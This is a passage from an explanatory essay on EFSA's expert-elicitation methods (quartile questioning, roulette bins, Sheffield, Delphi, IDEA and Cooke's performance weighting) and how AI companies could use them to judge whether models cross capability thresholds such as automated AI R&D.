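The experts then do a practice round on a quantity that the elicitor knows and they don't. In EFSA's invented workshop on the new bacterium, the quantity is the area of the Mediterranean Sea. The elicitor reveals the true figure afterwards, so the experts can see how far off they were and whether their ranges were wide enough.

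Before answering the real questions, the group reviews all the evidence together. This counters availability bias, because everyone has then seen the dull studies as recently as the memorable ones. The experts may discuss how good the evidence is, but not what the answer might be, because any number someone mentions could become an anchor.

### One expert's answers

In the workshop, four experts privately estimate how many bacteria per gram a food will contain when it reaches the end user, if it contained 100 per gram when it crossed the border. EFSA publishes their estimates.

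The experts begin with plausible limits, the lowest and highest values that would not greatly surprise them. Their lower limits range from 0 to 25 and their upper limits from 1,000 to 5,000. The elicitor asks whether all the contamination could plausibly disappear, and the group settles on limits of 5 and 5,000. Starting with the limits keeps the experts from anchoring their other judgments on a best guess. The limits can act as anchors too, but they pull in opposite directions, and EFSA expects the two effects to partly cancel out.

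Each expert then writes down a median, the value that the true level is equally likely to be above or below. Expert 1 chooses 200. The elicitor can check this with an imaginary bet. If Expert 1 would rather bet on "above 200" than on "below 200", the median is too low.

Beginners tend to put the median halfway between the limits, which here would be about 2,500. That is a poor choice for a quantity that grows by multiplying. EFSA suggests thinking in ratios instead. The midpoint is then about 158, which is roughly 32 times 5 and 1/32 of 5,000, and is much closer to what Expert 1 chose. The elicitor should treat such arithmetic as a prompt for thought, since the evidence may point elsewhere.

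Last, the elicitor asks for the quartiles. For the lower one, the expert supposes that the level is below 200 and chooses a new median for that range. Expert 1 chooses 100, and then 400 for the upper quartile in the same way. These answers divide the whole range into four parts (5 to 100, 100 to 200, 200 to 400 and 400 to 5,000), and the expert should be equally willing to bet on each. Because the food started with 100 bacteria per gram, Expert 1 has also given a 25% probability that contamination falls on the way.

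EFSA prefers quartiles to more extreme percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th, because the research it reviewed found less overconfidence with moderate ones. Quartiles are also easier to judge, because an expert can compare two equally likely ranges directly, while few people have an intuitive sense of a 1-in-20 chance. Where an assessment does need the 5th percentile, the elicitor can offer a bag with one red ball and 19 blue ones. The expert should be equally willing to bet on drawing the red ball or on the true value lying below their 5th percentile.

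The elicitor asks for low and high values separately. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), the psychologists Soll and Klayman suggested that this makes people draw on more evidence, much as they do when told to consider the opposite of what they believe.

This sequence would suit Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D, which is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. The elicitor would ask each expert for the ratio of the current rate to the former rate, without mentioning the threshold. An expert who put the upper quartile at 2 would have given a 25% probability that the rate had at least doubled, without the threshold influencing the answer. This would work better with outsiders, because Anthropic's own researchers know the policy.

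### Chips instead of percentiles

Some experts find it easier to build a picture of a distribution than to name quartiles. In the roulette method, the elicitor divides the range between the limits into about 10 equal bins and gives the expert 20 chips to distribute among them. Each chip represents a 5% probability, so four chips in the bin from 0 to 10 mean a 20% probability that the true value lies there. The expert can see the overall shape and move chips until it looks right.

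The bins at the two ends should stay empty unless the limits are physical, such as zero. An expert who wants to put chips in those bins has set the limits too close together.

Psychologists have found that the number of options people see affects the probabilities they give, so a different set of bins might produce a different curve. Experts also cannot express a probability of 1% with twenty chips, because each chip represents 5%. EFSA lets the elicitor use any number of chips, and 100 would be better when the main concern is a small chance of a terrible outcome.

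### From a few points to a curve

EFSA wants a full probability curve because a best estimate can mislead. Suppose that 2% of mosquitoes survive one application of a spray. Then 0.04% should survive two, which is below the 0.05% level of concern. But if the survival rate is the same for both applications and equally likely to be anything from 0% to 4%, an average of 0.053% survive both, and the chance of exceeding 0.05% is about 44%.

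No expert can draw such a curve directly, so the elicitor fits one to the few points the expert has given. In EFSA's example, an expert gives 5, 20 and 60 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, with limits of 0 and 100. (These percentiles are more extreme than the ones EFSA recommends, but the fitting works in the same way.)

The elicitor chooses a gamma distribution, a family of curves that begin at zero and have a long tail to the right. Its height at x is proportional to x^(a−1) · e^(−bx), where a is the shape and b the rate. If F(x) is the probability that the curve gives to values up to x, a computer searches for the a and b that minimise

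(F(5) − 0.05)² + (F(20) − 0.5)² + (F(60) − 0.95)² + (F(100) − 1)²

EFSA's answer is approximately a = 2.2 and b = 0.09. Recomputing the probabilities shows a close fit:

| Value | Expert's probability of being at or below it | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 50% | 47.7% |
| 60 | 95% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.8% |

The third term of the formula printed in the manual has F(20), which must be a misprint for F(60). As printed, the formula would require the curve to put both 50% and 95% of the probability below 20, and the best compromise would be 72.5%. But EFSA's curve puts 47.7% below 20.

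The curve implies many judgements that the expert never made, so the elicitor has to check it. EFSA's curve puts about a third of the probability below 15, a third between 15 and 28, and a third above 28. If the expert would rather bet on one of these ranges than on another, the curve is wrong. The elicitor should also read out some extreme values, such as the curve's 1% chance of a value below about 2 and 1% chance of one above about 78. An expert who can easily think of reasons for a value of 80 has probably been overconfident and can revise their answers.

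An expert may agree with whatever the elicitor reads out. The elicitor can instead ask for the thirds without showing the curve and then compare them with it, which is a better test but tires people.

Even when a curve fits the expert's answers well, small errors can matter for a threshold judgement. The expert gave a 5% chance of a value above 60, and the curve gives 3.8%. If 60 were the threshold, the curve would understate the expert's probability of crossing it by almost a quarter. The elicitor should therefore ask for the probability of crossing the threshold directly, after the expert has given the other answers, and use that answer if it differs from the curve.

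EFSA also accepts that all these numbers are imprecise, since the same expert might answer differently on another day. It recommends shifting the curves slightly and rerunning the assessment to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Words with numbers attached

Quartiles work for quantities, but many conclusions are statements that are either true or false, such as "this additive damages genes" or "this model has crossed the threshold". For these, EFSA's approximate probability scale, which it adapted from the one used by the UN's climate panel, lets experts choose a range:

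| If the statement is probably true | Probability | If it is probably false | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 99–100% | Almost impossible | 0–1% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% | Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
| Very likely | 90–95% | Very unlikely | 5–10% |
| Likely | 66–90% | Unlikely | 10–33% |

Anything from 33% to 66% is "about as likely as not".

The scale suits quick exercises. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation (EKE)* (Sahlin, Álvarez Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a semi-formal version of the Sheffield method in which a working group can give approximate probabilities instead of exact ones. EFSA's working groups often use semi-formal versions.

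Besides the ambiguity of words, Benford and colleagues give a more practical reason for attaching numbers to them. Many decisions compare quantities, such as how much of a chemical people eat and how much is harmful, so the decision-maker needs a numerical measure of each quantity's uncertainty. Words are also hard to combine reliably. In another version of the mosquito example, "small" means 1% to 15% and "very small" means under 1%. The reasonable-sounding rule that "small" times "small" makes "very small" can then fail, because 15% of 15% is 2.25%, which is above the 1% limit.

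Probability ranges can be combined, though the result can be disappointingly wide. Anthropic's R&D threshold has two conditions. If experts judged each of them "likely", the probability that both hold could be anywhere from 32% to 90%, depending on how strongly the two are correlated. A company that got this result would know to ask for narrower ranges, or to ask directly how probable it is that both conditions hold.

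The scale would have clarified METR's view that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D. On EFSA's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 10% to 33%, which would be alarming for such a capability. METR doesn't use the scale, so readers can't tell whether it meant a much lower probability.

Assessors cannot quantify some uncertainties. Benford and colleagues require assessors to describe these in words alongside the probability, and to make clear that the probability depends on assumptions about these uncertainties. It is also unclear whether the public reads the scale as intended. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, found limited evidence on the best way to present such probabilities and based some of their advice on judgement.

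There is also a dispute about whether a probability range makes sense for a one-off event, which either happens or doesn't. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend asking for lower and upper bounds anyway, because this makes people think about how they might be wrong. They recommend using only the best estimate in calculations. They think it is sensible to believe that bounds improve the best estimate, but say this hasn't been tested enough.

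### How well these steps work

Most studies of these biases used people who were not experts, often psychology students. EFSA admits this, and it would be a serious weakness if experts were much better at judging their own uncertainty. People's 90% ranges typically contain the truth about half the time. *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, compared information technology professionals with students at the University of California, San Diego, asking both groups about the IT industry and about the university. The two groups were about equally overconfident, because the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower. Staff at an AI company may likewise be better than outsiders at guessing what a model can do, but no better at judging how far off their guesses are.

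Asking for the limits separately does help. In 2004 Soll and Klayman asked people either for one 80% range or for a low value and a high value separately, each with 90% confidence. The two formats should produce the same range, but people were less overconfident with the second. According to a LessWrong essay co-written by Mandelkern, in an experiment that compared the two formats, the ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave a single range and 57% when they gave the limits separately.

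In the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method, experts give a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and only then state how confident they are that the truth lies between the limits. They therefore never have to construct a range to fit a given percentage. Analysts later rescale the ranges to a common confidence level so they can compare them. If an expert gives limits of 10 and 40, a best guess of 20 and 60% confidence, the analyst multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/60 to get an 80% range of about 7 to 47.

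*How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes results from a test of this four-step question on experts. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, so they were overconfident by 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). The researchers called this a substantial improvement on earlier studies. But those studies may have asked harder questions, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the fourth step.

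In a threshold judgement, the important error is at one end of the range. If the truth falls outside the range equally often on each side, these results imply the following:

| Format | 80% ranges that contained the truth | Chance that the truth exceeds the upper limit (stated as 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| One range | 39% | About 30% |
| Separate limits | 57% | About 21% |
| Four-step question | 68% | About 16% |

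Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because they come from the same experiment, while the third comes from different people answering different questions. Still, even the best result suggests that a risk manager should read an expert's "10%" as something like 16%.

Some evidence supports the roulette method too. In a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran tested a similar technique, in which people assign a probability to every bin across the whole range of possible values. The resulting ranges contained the true value significantly more often than when people gave either a 90% range or separate 5th and 95th percentiles.

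But using bins does not eliminate overconfidence. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) used them in three experiments on everyday quantities, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. Participants' distributions were about as wide as the actual spread among commuters, but they should have been wider because participants did not know the average commute either. Participants were aware that they didn't know it, but did not know how to account for that.

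Suppose commuting times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, and a person's guess at the average could be off by about 10 minutes. Their curve for a single commute should then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18 minutes, but people tend to give something close to 15. EFSA's question about the bacterium on a single journey can easily lead to the same mistake.

The evidence for the rest of the procedure is thin. Hanea and colleagues say the advice on training comes from good practice rather than formal studies, and the only evidence they know of for giving feedback comes from studies of undergraduates. They list "Does de-biasing work?" among the field's open questions. They know of no study that measured how the number of questions in a day affects the answers, although they mention advice that 20 is reasonable. The 12 EFSA courses that Sahlin and colleagues ran had 149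 participants in total, who rated them 4.2 out of 5 on average, but nobody checked whether the participants' estimates improved.

An AI company with little time should therefore start with the question format, which has the best evidence behind it. Asking for low and high values separately adds perhaps a minute per question.

### When users misjudge a model's help

A better question format widens people's ranges but does little to correct a wrong best guess. METR's trial with programmers shows how wrong the best guesses of a tool's own users can be.

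Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

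The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, puts the slowdown between −0.2% and 41.6%, while METR's interval runs from 1.6% to 39%. The reanalysis leaves it just possible that AI made no difference. But the 20% saving the developers estimated is far outside both intervals, so the finding that they misjudged the effect is much firmer than the finding that AI slowed them down.

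The projects were large and mature, with high standards for new code, and the developers already knew them extremely well. Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would be no better.

The slowdown did not last. *Counting the Bandages* reports that in METR's late-2025 follow-up, developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI by one method and 25% less by another. The exact figures are unreliable because only nine developers returned and METR warned about selection effects. A year later, METR estimated that AI was speeding up R&D inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

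If the follow-up is roughly right, the belief that AI saves users 20% of their time was badly wrong in early 2025 but about right by the end of the year. A survey of users would have produced much the same answer both times, so a company relying on it would have missed the change.

Most of these developers had used AI models for tens or hundreds of hours, and they had just spent weeks switching between working with AI and without it. But a developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the task would have taken without it. Anthropic's staff had the same problem when they judged Mythos Preview from daily use. They could see the model's mistakes, but not how their projects would have gone without it.

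I don't think a company should count on its staff to overestimate what a model can do. The developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them, and if Anthropic's staff do the same, the model is further from the R&D threshold than they think. But a trial with 16 people cannot show that users always err in that direction. Judging how much time a tool saves is also different from judging whether it could replace you, which people may have reasons to deny.

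EFSA's interview would not have corrected the developers' error, since nearly all the best guesses were wrong in the same direction, but better evidence might have. An AI company could randomly select a small share of its internal tasks for staff to do without AI, time them, and show the results to its experts before they give their plausible limits. Some employees would refuse to work without the model, and those who agreed might not be typical. The comparison would also leave out projects that nobody would attempt without AI. The experts would still have to estimate how much those projects speed up research, but they could start from a measured figure for the rest.

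## Combining the answers of several experts

A risk assessment usually needs one probability distribution for each quantity, but a panel of experts produces several. In EFSA's invented workshop on the new bacterium, the food starts its journey with 100 bacteria per gram. The four experts privately gave these estimates of the level on arrival:

| Expert | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
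|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 100 | 350 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| 4 | 125 | 500 | 1,500 |

The quickest way to combine the experts' answers is to average their medians. The mean is 288 and the midpoint of the middle two is 275. The geometric mean (the fourth root of all four multiplied together), which suits a quantity that grows by multiplying, is 243. The choice among these hardly matters, but none of them shows how much the experts disagree. Expert 3 thinks contamination is as likely to fall as to rise, while Expert 4 gives even odds that it will grow more than fivefold. They differ even more about very high levels. Expert 2 gives a 25% chance of more than 2,000 bacteria per gram, while Expert 1's answers imply about 1% if fitted with a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a scale of ratios). If 2,000 were enough to make people ill, a reader who saw only the average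 would not know that one expert saw a serious danger and another almost ruled it out.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, warn against averaging each column, which here would give quartiles of 86, 288 and 1,100. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 10 and 20, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 80 and 90, averaging the limits gives a range of 45 to 55, which both experts consider very unlikely. In 18 of 33 past studies, distributions made this way matched the known answers so badly that a standard statistical test rejected them.

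Averaging the probabilities is safer. For every possible level, the analyst averages the four experts' probabilities that the true value is lower. With lognormal curves, the panel's quartiles are then about 74, 245 and 850.

EFSA's three methods differ in what happens before this final step, and in whether every expert counts equally.

### The Sheffield method

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield method at the University of Sheffield. The experts meet for a workshop and first make their judgements privately. The elicitor then shows everyone's answers under anonymous labels, and the experts discuss why the answers differ.

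In EFSA's example, the discussion uncovers mistakes. Expert 1 had assumed that the food travels under controlled conditions, learns that most of it doesn't, and decides that their own estimates were too low. After advice from a specialist, Experts 2 and 4 accept that levels of 1,500 or 2,000 can occur, but on fewer than a quarter of journeys. Averaging the original answers would have included all three errors.

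The elicitor asks the experts to agree on what an "intelligent and impartial observer" might reasonably believe after hearing the discussion, which they can do while still holding different views themselves. An expert who still favours 500 can accept that such an observer would give some weight to the other experts' views. If the experts cannot agree on what the observer would believe, the elicitor records a separate distribution for each camp.

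The four experts agree on quartiles of 100, 275 and 950. The elicitor fits a curve to these, but its upper quartile is only 840, and the experts feel that it understates the risk of high levels. So they raise the median to 330, and the next curve, with quartiles of 110, 310 and 900, satisfies them. This solution is slightly odd, because the group changed its judgement about the median to correct the top of the range, when the elicitor could have tried a different family of curves.

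Under EFSA's method, the elicitor can check for false agreement by calculating the simple average of the experts' original curves without showing it to them. If the agreed curve is much narrower than this average, the elicitor has to be satisfied that the discussion justified the extra confidence. Here the agreed upper quartile is about 8 times the lower one, compared with about 11 times in the average, so the group became somewhat more confident. The record includes reasons for the increase.

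The Sheffield method's main advantage is that experts can correct one another. But it works best with no more than six to eight people, takes at least a day to elicit the first quantity, and relies heavily on the elicitor to keep one or two people from dominating. There is also little evidence about its accuracy. Hanea and colleagues knew of only one study that had compared a Sheffield group's answers with the truth. In that study, a group of three experts did better than any of them had done alone.

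The question about an impartial observer is attractive for an AI company because it asks employees to set aside their own interest in the answer. However, the method records a final distribution only for the group. If a junior researcher gave in to a senior manager during the discussion, an outsider could see how far the group had moved but not what the researcher still believed.

### The Delphi method

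The Delphi method replaces the workshop with questionnaires. Experts answer separately and give their reasons. The organisers send everyone all the answers and reasons without names, so the experts cannot tell which came from a senior colleague. The organisers then ask the same questions again. After two or three rounds, they average the final distributions, usually with equal weights.

According to research that EFSA cites, accuracy tends to improve from one round to the next because participants with less expertise change their answers more. However, many of those studies used students.

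EFSA puts the same four experts through an invented Delphi exercise, and this time none of them changes their numbers in the second round. Their written reasons help explain why. One expert writes "I guess", another thinks the figure is "the average", and Expert 3 gives no reason. Expert 1's mistake about travelling conditions is never discovered. Because both exercises are invented, they can't show that one method is more accurate, but they illustrate how much Delphi depends on good written reasons. EFSA tells organisers to ask for fuller explanations when experts give short ones.

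Delphi can include many people in different countries, but it is slow. EFSA allows five to ten weeks for each round, so two rounds could take 20 weeks, although later rounds may go faster. OpenAI took less than four weeks to settle whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Delphi would suit questions that an AI company can settle well before a release, such as how much help to a novice should count as "meaningful".

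### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol keeps Delphi's private answers but adds a discussion. Experts first investigate the question alone and give their estimates. They then see everyone's anonymous answers, discuss the differences and privately answer again. Analysts average the second set, so the experts don't have to agree.

Food Standards Australia New Zealand used the protocol in 2023 to find out which foods cause which illnesses. Hanea, Smiljanic and Daughtry describe the exercise in *Structured expert judgement elicitation for the attribution of food commodity and pathogen*. It had 72 questions, such as what share of Campylobacter infections comes from lamb. Thirteen experts joined and ten completed both rounds, with two three-hour online discussions between the rounds. The discussions took place about four months after the first contact with the experts, but an exercise with only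 a few questions could be much quicker.

IDEA is probably the best of these methods for a threshold judgement. Each expert gives a private estimate before the discussion and another after it, so a reviewer can check whether everyone moved towards the most senior person's view. Hanea and colleagues report, from the few data sets available, that experts tend to stay close to their first estimates unless they hear a good reason to move, and that discussion usually improves the group's answer.

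### Cooke's classical model

So far, every expert has had equal weight. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who have shown they judge uncertainty well. Besides the real questions, experts answer seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. In EFSA's example, one seed question is about the number of Campylobacter bacteria in a chicken's gut just before transport, which researchers had measured. EFSA recommends at least ten seed questions for each field the panel covers.

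For each question, an expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares that the intervals actually contain s₁ to s₄. With N seed questions, the analyst calculates

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

and counts the term for an empty interval as zero. The result is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the p-value of this result, meaning the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. The analyst gets it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is excellent, and a score near 0 means that luck is a very poor explanation for the expert's errors.

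An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the method also has an information score. This compares the expert's distribution with an even spread over a background range, which is just wide enough to hold everyone's answers and the true value, plus a margin of 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the background range that the expert's four intervals cover, the score for one question is

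p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

On a background range of 0 to 100, an expert who gives 5, 40 and 90 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles gets an information score of only 0.03, while one who gives 20, 30 and 50 gets 0.86. The analyst averages each expert's scores over the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst can set the cut-off or let the software choose the one that gives the combined distribution the best score. In practice, calibration affects the weights far more than information does, because calibration scores often differ between experts by a factor of thousands.

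### Three invented experts

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its model would raise novices' success rate on a set of laboratory tasks by more than 10 percentage points. Three experts answer this and ten seed questions:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
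| Information score | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.004 |
| Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05 | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| Probability of a rise above 10 points | 40% | 30% | 1% |

Expert C is very confident, but C's 90% ranges contained only four of the ten true answers. The combined probability of a rise above 10 points is 24% with equal weights and 35% with performance weights. If the company's leadership had decided to add safeguards at 30%, the choice of weights would determine whether they were added, so the company should choose the weights before anyone answers.

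The weights are not very stable. If one of the two true answers above Expert B's upper limit had been slightly lower and fallen inside B's range, B's calibration score would be 0.71 and B's weight 72%. The combined probability would fall only to 33%, because A and B largely agree, but it could change much more on a panel whose best experts disagreed.

Real scores can be just as uneven. In the Australian and New Zealand exercise, which added 12 seed questions to the IDEA protocol, the ten experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.0001 to 0.64. Without a cut-off, three of them would have held 89% of the weight. The equally weighted and performance-weighted combinations had the same calibration score, 0.37, but the team used the performance-weighted one because it was more informative (0.27 against 0.18). One expert beat both combinations on both scores, but relying on that person alone for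 72 questions would still have been risky, since the scores were based on only 12 answers.

### Do performance weights help?

The main argument for weighting experts unequally is that most are poorly calibrated. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies conducted since 2006. Only 133 of the 516 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, a conventional limit for statistical tests. Most panels included one or two who did, and equal weighting gives them no more influence than the others.

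Judging the weights on the same seed questions that produced them would be circular. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the method gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly, and how well it performs on questions not used to set the weights. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights without it and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Other researchers extended the test and found a significant advantage with 28 studies but not with 40.

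Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke explain this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. They have done equally well, so they get equal weights, and their combined probability of tails is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tails result, the expert who favours heads now seems to have done better and gets four times the weight. The combined probability of tails then falls to 32%, although the toss it has to predict was tails. Leaving out a heads result lowers the combined probability of heads in the same way, so every left-out toss looks harder to predict than it should.

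Newer tests leave out more questions at once. They calculate weights from 80% of the seed questions, use them to predict the answers to the other 20%, and repeat this for every possible split. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights had a better combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. In the larger collection of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found the same in 42, and the combined score was typically 1.6 times as high.

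That advantage came entirely from narrower distributions. The average calibration score was slightly worse with performance weights, at 0.43 against 0.54. The worst mistake in a threshold judgement is to give too little probability to a dangerous result, so a company might reasonably prefer a wider distribution that is a little better calibrated.

Performance weights do look better when the goal is only a best guess. Cooke and colleagues found that, compared with averaging the experts' medians, using the median of the performance-weighted distribution reduced the prediction error by 58%, while using the median of the equally weighted distribution reduced it by 29%.

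Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, both members of the working group behind EFSA's manual, argued that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits, mainly because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is hard to construct. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had taken no account of the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the question.

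Cooke has since produced good evidence that the measure reflects real differences in how well experts judge uncertainty, at least within one set of questions. If the differences were just luck, randomly shuffling the panel's answers to each question among its members should not matter. Cooke and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. By luck alone, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in only two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

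The objection about validity is harder to answer, because these tests use some seed questions to predict others, while a decision-maker cares about the real question. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, notes that the true answers to the real questions became known in only a few studies, and usually too late for the decision. Cooke and his collaborators also did much of the testing themselves, although on public data. Performance weights are therefore worth using when the seed questions closely resemble the real one, but the less they resemble it, the weaker the case for using the weights.

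### The WHO's 134 panels

The World Health Organization used Cooke's method to estimate the global burden of foodborne disease. It needed to know how much of each disease reaches people through food rather than through water, soil, animals or other people, and most countries had little data on this. The study had 72 experts on 134 panels. Panels had 13 members on average, so the average expert sat on about 24 of them. The organisers questioned the experts in five languages and scored them on 10 to 15 seed questions.

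Individually, the experts were less well calibrated than those in most other studies. Equal weighting raised the panels' calibration to an acceptable level but produced wide distributions. Performance weighting narrowed the distributions and kept the calibration acceptable.

Colson and Cooke left the WHO study out of their comparison because panels with many of the same members are not independent. Several panels that an AI company drew from one group of employees would not be independent either.

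### When not to combine

In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked 12 experts how many deaths in the United States would be prevented by reducing air pollution from fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. Ten were at least 90% sure that long-term exposure to the particles causes deaths, while the other two gave probabilities of 70% and 35%. The agency published the experts' distributions side by side instead of merging them, so readers could see how much the estimated benefits of a rule depended on which expert they believed.

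An average would have hidden one expert's view that the particles probably did not cause these deaths at all. If the ten confident experts had given 95% each, the mean for all 12 would have been 88%.

EFSA warns that pressure on experts to converge can be dangerous in risk analysis. In its Delphi exercises, the organisers should run another round or return the problem to the Working Group if the answers settle into two groups. Hanea and colleagues see a case for presenting several estimates when experts belong to different schools of thought, but say most decisions need a single one.

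For example, *Dietary reference values for sodium* (Turck, Castenmiller and colleagues, 2019) had to advise the European Commission on how much sodium is adequate and safe to eat. The evidence was conflicting, as higher intake seemed to go with more coronary heart disease but fewer strokes. Members of EFSA's working group weighed this evidence in a formal expert elicitation, and the panel then recommended 2.0 grams a day for adults. A government setting a salt target would have had little use for a separate curve from each expert.

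An AI company also has to reach a single decision, but its leaders can look at each expert's distribution first. Suppose five employees each give a 5% probability that a model has crossed a threshold, and five outsiders each give 45%. The average is 25%, which is nobody's estimate. The leaders would learn more from finding out what the outsiders had noticed, or what the employees knew that the outsiders didn't, than from the average. The company should publish the anonymous individual estimates along with any combined figure.

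### Seed questions for judges of AI capability

Whichever method a company uses, seed questions would show whether its judges deserve trust. Hanea and colleagues consider results from ongoing experiments ideal, because nobody knows them yet. AI companies have an advantage here over food agencies, since they run new tests all the time. They would only have to collect their judges' estimates before each test, for example:

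| Seed question | Time until the answer is known |
|---|---|
| How many of 20 recently discovered security flaws will the model exploit? | Days |
| What will it score on a benchmark that nobody has yet run on it? | Days |
| How much will better prompts and tools raise an older model's score? | Weeks |
| How much longer will a random sample of staff tasks take without AI? | Weeks |
| How much will the model improve novices' success rate in a laboratory trial? | Months |

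The result of METR's trial with programmers would have made an excellent seed question, because even the outside experts wrongly expected AI to save time. It is now too well known to use, but similar trials of new models would work.

The questions have to cover the same subject as the judgement. Someone who predicts cybersecurity scores well may know little about what novices can do in a laboratory, so each area needs its own set of at least ten questions. Judges should also not have seen early results. Otherwise, employees might score better than outsiders because a colleague had told them the answer.

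The results would also need to come from different kinds of tests. The calibration formula treats each seed question as separate evidence, but ten tests of one model are closely related. If a model turns out somewhat stronger than a judge expected on all ten, every result might be above the judge's median, with nine still inside the 90% ranges. The judge's calibration score would then be 0.003, as if they had made ten separate mistakes, although their only mistake was to underestimate the model. Results from several models and several months would reduce this problem.

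Seed questions that resemble the threshold for automated R&D are much harder to find. Seed questions need measurable answers, so they would mostly cover work the model already does well, as Anthropic's formal tests of Mythos Preview do. An expert could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about whether the model can replace a senior researcher.

Ten questions also provide very little evidence of how well a judge estimates small probabilities. A well-calibrated judge should see a result above their 95th percentile only once in 20 questions, on average, so ten questions can reveal gross overconfidence but cannot distinguish a judge whose "5%" events happen 5% of the time from one whose "5%" events happen 10% of the time.

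A good score also would not show that a judge was being honest about the threshold. An employee who wanted to release the model could answer every seed question carefully and then understate the one probability that might delay the release. Unlike the answers to the seed questions, the true value of that probability may never be known.

A company that tries this for the first time should therefore give its judges equal weights and publish their anonymized seed scores with the result. If the judges who thought the threshold was far away were also the most overconfident, readers could take that into account. After assessing a few models, the company would have enough scores to see whether performance weights would have improved its predictions.

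## A complete agency example: combined pesticide residues and a safety threshold

In 2020 EFSA published a judgement with the same form as an AI threshold judgement. Regulators had set a safety threshold, and EFSA had to judge whether Europeans' exposure exceeded it and say how certain it was. *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects* (Craig, Dujardin and colleagues, 2020) assessed whether combined exposure to residues in food of pesticides that can harm the thyroid gland was above the threshold. *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides* (Anastassiadou, Choi and colleagues, 2021) did the same for pesticides that block acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that prevents nerves and muscles from becoming overstimulated.

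According to EUbusiness' *Cumulative risk of pesticides* (2019), regulators had until then estimated the risk to consumers one pesticide at a time. EU law also requires them to consider combined effects once suitable methods exist, and EFSA began developing those methods in 2007.

### A line at 100

Toxicologists start from the highest dose of a pesticide that caused no harm in animal studies. The margin of exposure is that dose divided by the amount a person takes in. At a margin of 300, a person takes in 1/300 of that dose.

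For several pesticides, EFSA adds up the reciprocals of the separate margins:

1/M = 1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + 1/M₃ + …

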